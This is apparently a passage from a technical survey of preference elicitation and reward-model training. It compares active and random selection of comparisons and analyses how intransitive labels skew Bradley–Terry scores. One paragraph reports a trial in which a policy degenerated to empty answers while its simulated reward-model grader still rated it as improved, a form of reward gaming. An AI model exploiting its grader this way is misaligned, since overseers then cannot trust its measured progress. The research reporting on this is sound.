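Correct answers can't repair an earlier mistake. Suppose the true w is 0.3 and the first question asks whether w is above or below 0.5. If the person answers wrongly, the feasible set becomes the interval from 0.5 to 1. Even if the next nine answers are all correct, each one only moves the upper end closer to 0.5. The method finishes with an interval 0.001 wide and an estimate that is off by 0.2.

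Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, identify this as the likely reason the original polyhedral method did poorly when people made many errors. The problem may also get worse as the method proceeds, because cuts through the centre tend to produce comparisons between outputs with similar rewards, and people make the most mistakes on those.

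### Why a cycle leaves nothing

Labels in a cycle have an even more drastic effect. If the labels prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, they impose three constraints:

θᵀ(φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0
θᵀ(φ(B) − φ(C)) > 0
θᵀ(φ(C) − φ(A)) > 0

Adding the left sides cancels every feature, which leaves 0 > 0. No weights can satisfy all three constraints, so the feasible set is empty. A neural reward model can't satisfy them either, because it also gives each output one score. If the constraints allow ties, the only functions that satisfy them give all three outputs the same score.

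A developer who chooses one comparison at a time may never see the feasible set become empty. Once someone has preferred A to B and B to C, every function in the set scores A above C. Comparing A with C would not cut the set, so the rule never selects that comparison. Toubia and colleagues note that the original method chooses its questions so that the polyhedron never becomes empty. This keeps the program running, but it also prevents the program from collecting the label that would have exposed the contradiction. When annotators label 500 comparisons at once, the batch can include all three pairs.

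### Keeping the reward functions that disagree

The probabilistic polyhedral method assumes that each answer is correct with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.73 and the cut is even, the half of the set that agrees with the answer gets 73% of the weight and the other half gets 27%.

The method can recover from a wrong answer. In the earlier example, the wrong first answer leaves 27% of the weight on values of w below 0.5. If each later question splits the weight evenly, one correct answer raises that share to 39% and a second raises it to 58%.

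This method takes a lot of computing time because any subset of the answers might be the correct ones. Sixteen answers have 65,536 subsets, each with its own polyhedron, so the program works through those with the largest weights until it runs out of time.

In simulations with eight questions per person, the version that allows for errors did significantly better than the original method in 9 of 16 conditions, and in 12 when it also used prior information about the population. The gains were modest. For people who made many errors and differed widely in their preferences, the estimation error was 0.669 with random questions, 0.599 with the original method and 0.586 with the version that allows for errors.

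Toubia and colleagues also ran a field test with 2,255 wine drinkers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Each person answered two sets of ten questions chosen by different methods, then ranked six cases of wine, and most of them had a chance to win one. In Australia and New Zealand, predictions from the probabilistic method's questions correlated at 0.48 with people's rankings, compared with 0.45 for questions designed around the average consumer. In the United States, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.29. The overall difference was not quite significant at the 5% level.

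This test doesn't show how much the error model contributed, because the main experiment never compared the new method directly with the original one. The method for estimating the weights mattered at least as much as the choice of questions. Estimates from a Bayesian model that also learned from other respondents had an average correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for estimates based on the analytic centre.

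### Replacing the polyhedron with an ellipsoid

Sauré and Vielma, in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, avoid the growing number of polyhedra by using a normal distribution over the weights. After each answer, they calculate the new mean and covariance under Bradley–Terry noise, then replace the exact distribution with the normal one that matches them. The plausible weights form an ellipsoid, which each answer shrinks in the direction of the question without ruling out any weights completely.

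The value of a question then depends on the mean and variance of the reward gap. The best questions have a mean gap near zero (choice balance) and a large variance (post-choice symmetry). This method is close to D-optimal design, but it updates after every answer. Choosing a question took less than a third of a second on average.

Sauré and Vielma compared four methods on simulated people with 12 weights each. The table shows how many of 100 new comparisons each method predicted correctly after 16 questions:

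| Simulated people | Ellipsoidal | Original polyhedral | Probabilistic polyhedral | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many errors, similar preferences | 83% | 73% | 74% | 71% |
| Many errors, varied preferences | 82% | 74% | 76% | 66% |
| Few errors, similar preferences | 89% | 83% | 84% | 82% |
| Few errors, varied preferences | 87% | 84% | 83% | 76% |

The ellipsoidal method's lead is largest when people make many errors. In the first row, the probabilistic method reached 75% after four questions and was still at 75% after sixteen. But the ellipsoidal method was worse at predicting market shares, especially after few questions. The test also favours it because the simulated answers followed the noise model it assumes. It kept its lead when the prior was centred on the wrong average, and when the same Bayesian method was used to estimate the weights from the answers to each method's questions.

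### Allowing a limited amount of contradiction

A slack variable measures how far a label's constraint has to give way. Suppose each label requires a reward gap of at least 1, minus its slack:

r(winner) − r(loser) ≥ 1 − s, with s ≥ 0

For the three labels in a cycle, the gaps add up to zero, so the slacks must add up to at least 3. Three equal scores reach this minimum with a slack of 1 on each label. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C also reach it, with no slack on the first two labels and 3 on the last. Minimising the total slack therefore restores a solution, but it can't identify the wrong label in a cycle without other comparisons. Minimising the sum of the squared slacks gives all three the same score.

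In robust elicitation, Vayanos and colleagues limit the total slack instead of minimising it. They keep every reward function whose total slack is within the limit, then choose the option with the best worst case across those functions. In the cycle above, no reward function meets a limit below 3, while a limit of 3 allows both the tie and the ranking.

The robust method in the table, by Bertsimas and O'Hair, instead allows a fixed fraction of the answers to be reversed. Setting that fraction involves a trade-off. Suppose ten questions divide the feasible set into 1,024 equal pieces, one for each pattern of answers, and each answer is wrong with probability 0.27:

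| Reversals allowed | Chance that the true reward survives | Share of the set that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 47% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 90% | 38% |

Keeping the true reward with 90% probability requires discarding most of the information the ten labels seemed to provide. This may help explain why the robust method had the lowest accuracy in every row of the earlier table, although it also differed in choosing its questions by choice balance alone.

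Zilberstein and colleagues relax each constraint by a fixed tolerance δ to allow for people preferring an option that is worse by up to δ. In simulations with such answers and δ at 0.1, the error in the weights stayed below 0.35. The error was about 30% lower than with a competing method based on binary search, but up to seven times the target of 0.05. The simulated noise was mild because it could reverse an answer only when the gap between the options was smaller than δ, whereas Bradley–Terry noise can reverse any answer.

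### What limits these methods on neural reward models

A label still constrains a neural reward model, but the weights that satisfy it no longer form a half-space. The feasible set can be curved or split into separate pieces, so there is no simple centre to cut through. Freezing the rest of the network and treating only the last layer's weights as unknown makes the boundaries flat again. These boundaries apply only to the current features, which change when the rest of the network is retrained.

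Even then, the last layer has far too many weights. With six weights that add up to 1, ten comparisons that each halve the feasible set's volume reduce its width to a quarter in each direction, if it shrinks evenly. With 4,096 features, 5,000 such comparisons would only reduce the width to 43%. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed to guarantee a given precision grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. They also prove that if the reward can be any increasing function of the attributes, finding the best outcome can take exponentially many comparisons.

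Having so many weights also makes contradictions hard to detect. A theorem Cover published in 1965 implies that, with 4,096 features, some set of weights will almost certainly satisfy all 5,000 labels, even if annotators chose them at random, as long as the feature differences have no special relationships. A cycle is one such relationship, because its three differences add up to zero. But when every output appears in only one comparison, there are no cycles, and the developer can infer almost nothing about label quality from a feasible set that isn't empty.

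The constraints also assume that all the answers reflect one reward function, which may not be true of labels pooled from many annotators. Zilberstein and colleagues avoided this problem by learning separate weights for each participant and averaging them afterwards. Because the constraints ignore the size of the reward gaps, a reward function learned from them can rank outputs for best-of-N selection but can't determine how strongly to push a policy towards the better ones.

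These methods therefore suit smaller problems better, such as choosing the weights that combine separate scores for accuracy, clarity and tone into one reward. One person can answer a few dozen comparisons in sequence, and the developer can inspect the resulting weights.

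## Whether selected comparisons beat random ones

Every selection rule requires extra computing time, extra candidate outputs or waiting between batches, while random selection requires almost none of these. Among trials that give both the same budget, some report that a selection rule needs a tenth as many labels as random selection, and others find no gain. Much of the disagreement seems to come from what each trial trained, where its candidate pairs came from and who labelled them.

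### Mixed results from the start

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons of short clips of behaviour. They selected pairs by ensemble disagreement, a rule they called a crude approximation, and reported that in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a dissertation that set out to explain these mixed results, found that the benefit of selecting comparisons depends strongly on the environment and the task.

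The point at which selection begins may be part of the explanation. In a simulated running task, Shin and colleagues varied the number of random labels they collected before selection began. With 50 initial labels, selection by ensemble disagreement scored 41.6 and random selection scored 34.2. The lead was smaller with 25 or 100. They suggest that 25 labels are too few to estimate the ensemble's uncertainty, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without any selection.

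Newer trials on simulated control tasks also had mixed results. Zhou and Biyik found that selected comparisons clearly beat random ones when the uncertainty estimates came from an ensemble, a Laplace approximation or a last-layer method, but not when they came from dropout or their own subspace method. *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning from teachers with conflicting preferences, tested picking the most uncertain pairs from ten times as many candidates. The gain was modest, and how much behaviour each comparison covered mattered more than which pairs the teachers saw.

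### A negative result with human labels

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested selection rules on a language model with 417 million weights. They used about 93,000 human-labelled comparisons of summaries and hid each label until the comparison was selected. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one the rule ranked highest, up to a budget of 4,096 labels.

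One rule selected comparisons by predictive entropy, and another by variance across an ensemble. A third picked one ensemble member at random and selected the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward. In five runs of each, none was significantly more accurate than random selection with either 1,024 or 4,096 labels.

To find the cause, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels, treated its predictions as the truth, and checked whether the ensemble was most uncertain where it was most wrong. The rank correlation between its uncertainty and its error never exceeded 0.36, even with 42 members. Every member started from the same pretrained language model, which probably made them too similar to disagree where they were wrong. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated.

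This trial left little room for any selection rule to do well, because even a model of this size trained on the full dataset agreed with held-out human labels only about 62% of the time, about 12 percentage points better than guessing. Gleave and Irving also point out that newly written pairs of summaries might be more informative than the pairs already in the dataset.

### Rules that look for wide gaps

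*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports the broadest comparison of selection rules so far. Thirty open-weight language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion weights, each answered about 61,000 prompts. For every prompt, a selection rule picked two of the thirty answers, and an AI judge labeled the pair.

An ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen reward model gave each answer an estimated reward and a range around it. Besides double Thompson sampling, Melikidze and colleagues tested four rules that use these ranges:

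- InfoMax picks the pair whose predicted win probability is least certain, meaning that the distance between its upper and lower bounds is largest.
- MaxMinLCB picks the answer with the best worst case, measured by the lower bound on its chance of beating its toughest opponent, and pairs it with that opponent.
- Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random reward from each answer's range and takes the answer with the highest draw. It then draws again and takes the answer with the lowest.
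- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest upper bound on the chance that one answer beats the other.

Suppose four answers have these estimates:

| Answer | Estimated reward | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| C | 0 | −2.0 to 2.0 |
| D | −2.0 | −2.5 to −1.5 |

InfoMax picks C and D, because the chance that C beats D could be anywhere from 38% to 99%. MaxMinLCB picks A and B, and double Thompson sampling almost always does too. DeltaUCB picks A and D, and DRTS makes the same choice about 85% of the time.

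A and D are an odd choice by the standards of the earlier methods. A has a 98.2% to 99.8% chance of winning, so this is the least informative of the six possible pairs by InfoMax's measure. DRTS and DeltaUCB pick it because they are based on the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the difference in quality between two answers matters more for training than how good either answer is.

To test the rules, Melikidze and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each rule's labels. They trained it as a reward model and measured its accuracy on RewardBench 2. Separately, they trained it as a policy with direct preference optimisation and averaged its scores on four tests, covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general requests. The table shows the improvement over the untrained model. It also shows the average gap between the winner's and loser's scores,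 which the judge gave on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rule | Gap in judge scores | Reward-model gain | Policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.18 | 0.230 | 0.016 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| Always a small Qwen model against a large one | 1.63 | 0.100 | 0.137 |

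### Small gains for reward models

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise. By that standard, the two wide-gap rules beat random selection, InfoMax ties with it, and double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB do worse.

The wide-gap rules' lead is less secure than it looks in the table. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the process with five random seeds, the average gain was 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, close to the 0.278 from the single run with random selection. The repeats may have used different settings from the main run, because each rule had separate settings tuned for policies and for reward models.

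Tuning could also have inflated the original figures. Each rule had twelve possible combinations of settings, and Melikidze and colleagues kept the one that scored best on RewardBench 2. Random selection had no settings to tune. The best of twelve equally good runs will beat the average run by about 1.6 standard deviations by luck alone. Estimated from the spread between the repeats, this advantage is 0.041 for DRTS, which is more than its whole lead over random selection, and 0.018 for DeltaUCB, which is less than a third of its lead.

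DeltaUCB probably does have a small advantage, because it also led on the other prompt collections:

| Prompts | Random | InfoMax | Double Thompson sampling | DRTS | DeltaUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.278 | 0.297 | 0.224 | 0.312 | 0.339 |
| Skywork | 0.223 | 0.244 | 0.219 | 0.256 | 0.262 |
| UltraFeedback and Skywork | 0.269 | 0.300 | 0.247 | 0.309 | 0.292 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.360 | 0.306 | 0.243 | 0.348 | 0.383 |

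Its lead over random selection ranges from 0.023 to 0.061. On the Tulu 3 prompts, random pairs beat both InfoMax and DRTS.

The saving in labels was modest too, at about a third. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected comparisons to match the full set of roughly 60,000 collected without active selection. Melikidze and colleagues think random pairs do well here because a reward model benefits more from variety than from wide gaps. The fixed pairing of a small and a large Qwen model fits this view. It produced by far the worst reward model, with wider gaps than random pairs but answers from only two models.

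### Larger gains for policies

In policy training, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than 60,000 random ones. That is a saving of at least a factor of six, but it depends on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues also tried IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to direct preference optimisation that use different loss functions:

| Training method | Random | DRTS | DeltaUCB |
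|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.046 | 0.127 | 0.120 |
| IPO | 0.123 | 0.158 | 0.126 |
| SimPO | 0.166 | 0.181 | 0.175 |

With SimPO, DRTS's lead over random selection shrank to 0.015, no larger than the standard deviation between repeated training runs. Random pairs with SimPO did better than DRTS with direct preference optimisation, so changing the training method helped more than changing the selection rule. But random selection needed a large dataset to do this well, while the wide-gap rules approached their best results with much less data.

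### Selection while the policy is changing

In the trials so far, the candidate answers came from fixed models. In online training, the developer updates the policy after each batch of labels and draws the next candidates from the updated policy. Two recent trials of selection in this setting reached opposite conclusions.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. For each prompt, the current policy wrote 16 answers, and the program chose the pair whose win probability varied most across an ensemble of 100 heads. A larger reward model, which Google had trained on real human feedback, simulated the annotators. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance.

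The tenfold saving can't all be attributed to selection, because the method also updated the policy continuously and added a small constant to the training signal to keep the policy from deteriorating. A fairer baseline is the version that kept both features but picked two of the 16 answers at random. Asghari and colleagues say selection improved greatly on this baseline, but they show the gain only as the distance between two curves. They also project a thousandfold saving at one million labels by extending the curves far beyond the data.

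*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from selecting comparisons rather than choosing them at random. The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion weights, using an online version of direct preference optimisation, on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Several reward models and three versions of GPT-5 were each used in turn as the labeller. The selection rule first picked the prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the widest gap in implicit reward, a score based on how much training has changed an answer's probability.

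Across the 27 combinations of model, task and labeller in their results, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Random selection had the higher average in all six combinations that used GPT-5 models as labellers. In three of those six, all on general instructions, the policies trained on actively selected pairs beat their starting model in only 49% to 52% of comparisons, so training had produced almost no improvement.

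Selection seemed to protect one weaker model, Gemma-2B, from collapse when it trained on pairs about harmlessness. Random pairs lowered its accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by an average of 9.6 points with one labeller and 12.4 with another, while selected pairs hardly changed it. But each average covers only three runs, and the spread around the 9.6-point fall is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two almost none. On general instructions, selected pairs led to collapses of the same size, including one case where random pairs caused none.

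Oh and colleagues also measured computing time. A cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection, about 20 times as long. The difference matters when a fast reward model provides the labels, but much less when people do. If a cycle covers 64 labels, which was the batch size, selection adds less than three seconds of computing per label, whereas Gleave and Irving assume that a person needs about five minutes per comparison.

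The negative result has clear limits, most of which Oh and colleagues state. They tested only one selection rule on two datasets, with no model above 7 billion weights. The implicit reward is also zero for every answer before training, so the rule can't at first distinguish a wide gap from a near-tie. And because the labels trained the policy directly, the trial provides little evidence about choosing comparisons for a separate reward model.

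### Near-ties, wide gaps or random pairs

The trials seem to support three incompatible policies for choosing pairs. Zhao and Jun did best by labelling comparisons whose winner was still uncertain, which tend to have small gaps. Melikidze and colleagues did best with wide gaps. In other trials, no selection method beat choosing pairs at random.

| Trial | Labeller | Source of the pairs | What it trained | Best choice |
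|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | People | Existing dataset | Reward model | No rule beat random |
| Zhao and Jun | People | Existing dataset | Reward model | Winner still in doubt |
| Melikidze and colleagues | AI judge | 30 language models | Reward model and policy | Wide gaps |
| Asghari and colleagues | Simulated by a reward model | Current policy | Policy, with a reward model | High ensemble variance |
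| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 | Current policy | Policy | No consistent gain |

Part of the conflict is explained by whether the comparisons are used to train a reward model or a policy. Melikidze and colleagues used the same prompts, candidates and judge for both, and the ranking of the selection rules changed. InfoMax scored slightly higher than random selection for reward models but did much worse for policies. The fixed Qwen pairing was best for policies and worst for reward models. A likely reason is that a policy learns to write more like the winner and less like the loser, so it benefits from a good winner and a clearly worse loser, while a reward model also has to judge answers that are close in quality.

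Melikidze and colleagues also tested the effect of the candidate pool, but only for policies trained with DRTS. The policy gained 0.112 when all 30 models supplied answers, 0.017 when only the 15 largest did, and 0.090 when the five largest and five smallest did. Wide-gap rules apparently need some poor answers to choose from. This may be why the rule Oh and colleagues tested did so badly, since its candidates all came from a single policy. A developer who samples four outputs per prompt from one language model is in much the same position. However, Melikidze and colleagues didn't repeat random selection with the smaller pools, so we don't know how much of the advantage over random pairs was lost.

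Melikidze and colleagues argue that wide gaps work because their labels are less noisy, which is plausible, but none of the five trials isolated this effect. The judge in their trial ran without randomness and would have labelled a near-tie the same way every time, so the trial can't separate the effect of noise from other effects. A test would add different amounts of noise to the same labels and check whether the best gap grows. Noise also isn't the only possible reason to prefer wide gaps. In the one-feature calculation, where the best gap was about 2.4, wide gaps are informative because the features differ more.

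The starting model could matter in two ways. Oh and colleagues suspect that pretrained models have already learned so much that almost any sample of pairs is enough to steer them, but they didn't test this by varying the amount of pretraining. Gleave and Irving's explanation is that ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model are too alike. They measured the poor uncertainty estimates but didn't train an ensemble from several pretrained models to see whether selection would then work. Asghari and colleagues got good results from heads that shared one pretrained model, although they used 100 heads and gave each a fixed random component to keep them different.

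The results may also depend on whether the policy changes during collection. Dwaracherla and colleagues kept their language model fixed and found that choosing by variance fell behind because it kept choosing poor answers. Asghari and colleagues used nearly the same rule with a policy that kept improving, which would have removed many of those answers from the candidates. Nobody has compared the two setups directly.

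### What simulated labellers leave out

In three of the five trials, no person labelled any of the pairs. This affects the kind of inconsistency in the labels as well as the amount of noise. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* scored each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score won, so its labels could never form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Reward models that give each output a single score can't have circular preferences. Asghari and colleagues drew their labels at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, so any cycles in those labels came only from noise. The GPT-5 models in Oh and colleagues' trial were given both answers at once, so their preferences could have been circular, but the results don't include a count of cycles. Developers therefore can't learn from these trials which selection rule holds up best when human preferences are circular.

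A single judge also provides only one set of preferences, which may differ from the annotators'. The judge that Melikidze and colleagues chose agreed with people 62.7% of the time on one set of human comparisons. They had also tried labelling with a reward model that scored higher on RewardBench 2, but the resulting policies were much worse.

The risk grows when the simulated labeller also grades the result, as it did for Asghari and colleagues and for Oh and colleagues. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma-2B gradually stopped answering. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty. A person would have noticed this at once, but the reward model that had labelled the training pairs still rated the policy above its starting point more than 70% of the time.

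Trials with simulated labellers may also hide an advantage of wide-gap pairs. People can probably label an obvious winner faster and with less fatigue than a near-tie, whereas an AI judge takes equally long over both. The same annotation budget might therefore buy more wide-gap labels than near-tie labels, but these trials assumed every label cost the same.

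## What intransitive labels do to the reward model and to the selection

If people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the choice of comparisons affects only how quickly a reward model learns the right scores, but if they don't, it also affects which scores the reward model ends up with, however many labels the developer buys. Two developers can then ask the same people about the same outputs and get different winners, because one asked about certain pairs more often than the other did.

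### The closest scored model

When no set of scores matches people's preferences, training settles on the scores whose predictions come closest. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what "closest" means here. Up to constants, the average Bradley–Terry loss equals

misfit = sum over pairs of w × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

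Here w is the share of all labels that go to a pair, p is the true chance that its first output wins, and q is the chance the reward model predicts. The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p.

If some set of scores makes every q equal to p, the misfit is zero for any shares, and the sampling doesn't change the fitted scores as long as the comparisons link all the outputs. If no such scores exist, improving the fit on one pair worsens it on another, and the shares determine which pair is fitted less closely. This applies to every kind of misfit, including preferences that have a clear ranking but don't follow the logistic curve. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes the fitted scores as pulled towards the best transitive approximation,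 and calls the problem most severe when the data record only wins and losses, as most reward-model labels do.

Setting the slope of the misfit to zero gives one equation for each output:

sum over its opponents of w × (p − q) = 0

At the best fit, in other words, the model predicts exactly as many wins for each output as the labels gave it.

### One cycle, three winners

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. A, B and C could be three kinds of answer, such as brief, thorough and friendly, so that the developer can collect many labels on each pair.

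If each pair gets a third of the labels, three equal scores solve the equations. For A, the terms are (0.7 − 0.5) against B and (0.3 − 0.5) against C, which sum to zero. The same holds for B and C. The reward model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, although people have a clear preference in all three.

Now suppose 80% of the labels go to A–B and 10% to each of the other pairs. The equations for A and B become

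0.8 × (0.7 − q(A beats B)) = 0.1 × (0.7 − q(C beats A))
0.1 × (0.7 − q(B beats C)) = 0.8 × (0.7 − q(A beats B))

Together they make q(B beats C) equal to q(C beats A), so C must lie exactly halfway between A and B. If d is the gap between neighbours, A is 2d above B, and

0.8 × (0.7 − σ(2d)) = 0.1 × (0.7 − σ(−d))

The solution is d = 0.34. Moving the 80% to another pair rotates the result:

| Labels | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
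|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third on each pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 80% on A–B | 0.34 | −0.34 | 0 | A |
| 80% on B–C | 0 | 0.34 | −0.34 | B |
| 80% on C–A | −0.34 | 0 | 0.34 | C |

With 80% of the labels on A–B, the model predicts that A beats B 66% of the time, close to the true 70%. It also predicts that A beats C 58% of the time and that C beats B 58% of the time, when the true figure for both is 30%. Its accuracy is 62% on test labels with the same 80-10-10 split, but 43% on an equal mix of the three pairs, which is worse than guessing. A held-out set chosen by the same selection rule would therefore hide the problem.

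Like a selection rule, the language model can skew the split. If it mostly writes brief and thorough answers, it will fill the pool with A–B pairs. As training changes what it writes, the fitted scores can change even if nobody's preferences do.

### Equal sampling gives the Borda order

An output's Borda score is its average chance of beating another output drawn from a specified set. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if every pair is equally likely to be sampled, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs in the order of their Borda scores. The proof assumes unlimited labels and a model that can give any output any score.

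The equations above require each output's predicted win rates to have the same sum as its true win rates when every pair gets an equal share of the comparisons. An output with a higher fitted score has a higher predicted chance against every opponent, so its total is higher too. In the 0.7 cycle, each output wins 70% against one opponent and 30% against the other, so all three have a Borda score of 0.5 and their fitted scores tie.

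The Borda winner can differ from the output that a majority prefers to every other, which voting theorists call the Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the failures that reward modelling inherits from Borda voting. It doesn't take a cycle. Suppose three of five annotators rank the outputs A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A:

| Output | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
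|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A majority puts A first, but with equal sampling the reward model gives B the highest score because of its perfect record against C.

All five annotators agree about B and C, so a rule that selects uncertain pairs will soon stop choosing that pair. Solving the equations again shows that A gets the highest score if fewer than one label in seven goes to B–C and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs. Here the selection rule would bring the reward model closer to the majority, but the developer would have changed the winner unintentionally and might not notice.

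Annotators can also get a result they prefer under Borda voting by lying about their rankings. If the three annotators who favour A pretend to rank B last, B's Borda score falls to 0.4 and A wins under equal sampling as well.

### Labels that answer different questions

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the Borda result to study hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or mood. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore gives lower scores to responses that mention the grant, even though the information is a small nuisance to the majority and very valuable to the rest.

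If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every output, the fitted order still generally matches the order of average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover that order from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels.

The researchers tested a real case with Anthropic's dialogue data. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of those comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on the combined data has no input showing which criterion was used for each label. The researchers trained one model on each half and one on both, then gave all three pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful.

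| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is a compromise between two sets of preferences, and the misfit formula implies that the balance between them depends on the mix of labels. A selection rule that gave the harmlessness comparisons higher uncertainty scores would select more of them and shift that balance. The shift is inferred from the formula, and the experiment didn't test any mixes other than these three.

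### When scores can represent the majority

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, set a weaker standard for a reward model than Bradley–Terry does. The model only has to give a higher score to the output that a majority prefers, whatever the size of the majority. If no pair is tied, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every triple is enough.

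How often should we expect cycles? For three outputs, there are six possible rankings, and Liu and colleagues simulated random mixtures of annotators across them. About 6% of the mixtures produced a majority cycle. For larger sets, they prove that the chance of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

for n outputs, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The result needs at least three annotators, each with a consistent ranking. In one version, every ranking is equally likely. In the other, annotators favour some outputs over others, but the strength of that preference stays within fixed limits however many outputs there are.

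The exponential arises because each separate triple of outputs adds an independent chance of a cycle. With three annotators who rank at random, 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings for three outputs produce a cycle, or 5.6%. Thirty outputs contain ten separate triples, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 43%. With 300 outputs, it is at least 99.7%.

The theorem supports the claim that scores will rarely match the majority on every pair when there are many outputs to compare. This is narrower than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that training on a reward model will fail to represent human preferences effectively. A set with one cycle among thousands of triples counts the same as a set full of them, yet scores could still order most pairs in the first set correctly. The theorem also assumes random rankings, which means that no output is better than any other. Each prompt in the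 running example has only four outputs, so even under that assumption the chance of a cycle for a given prompt is between 5.6% and 22%.

### When standard training agrees with the majority

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that reward models work well in practice, despite following a voting rule with known faults, because each pair usually gets only one label. They prove that if every pair of outputs for a prompt gets exactly one label, standard training gives the highest score to the output that won all its comparisons, if there is one. If the labels form a complete ranking, training recovers it.

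With one label per pair, each win rate is 0 or 1, so an output's Borda score depends only on how many opponents it beat, and an output that beat them all always ranks first.

In this theorem, though, the "majority" for each pair is a single annotator's label. In the example with five annotators, suppose a random annotator labels each pair. A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, B wins both 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%. So A, which most annotators put first, is less likely to win both comparisons than B. A neural reward model also learns from thousands of similar prompts. If it treats their outputs as similar, it effectively averages the single labels into win rates, which restores the Borda order. This effect of averaging is an inference from the equations, and the theorem doesn't address it.

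The theorem also requires a label on every pair. It doesn't apply to the running example, which has 60,000 pairs but only 5,000 labels, whether the developer selects comparisons or draws them at random. Xiao and colleagues mention an earlier counterexample in which standard training disagrees with the majority because some pairs have more comparisons than others, an imbalance that a selection rule creates on purpose.

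When each pair does have several labels, they propose replacing them with a single majority label before training. The reward model then ranks outputs by the number of opponents they beat, which is the Copeland voting rule, and always puts a Condorcet winner first. Since each pair counts once however many labels it received, uneven sampling within the prompt no longer affects the scores. However, a 51% majority has the same effect as unanimity, and the 0.7 cycle still ends in a three-way tie.

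### What each selection rule does with a cycle

Everything in this part follows from the formulas for the rules and the fit, and isn't a result from an experiment.

Predictive entropy keeps selecting the three pairs in a cycle. With equal scores, each pair has a predicted probability of 0.5, so the cycle looks like three near-ties. If A–B gets more labels than the others, its fitted gap grows and the rule selects the other two pairs, which brings the scores back together. The predictions stay near 0.5 however many labels are collected, so the rule can keep spending budget on the cycle as long as the pool contains such pairs. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule, which drops a comparison once its winner is clear, has the same problem because the winner never becomes clear in a cycle.

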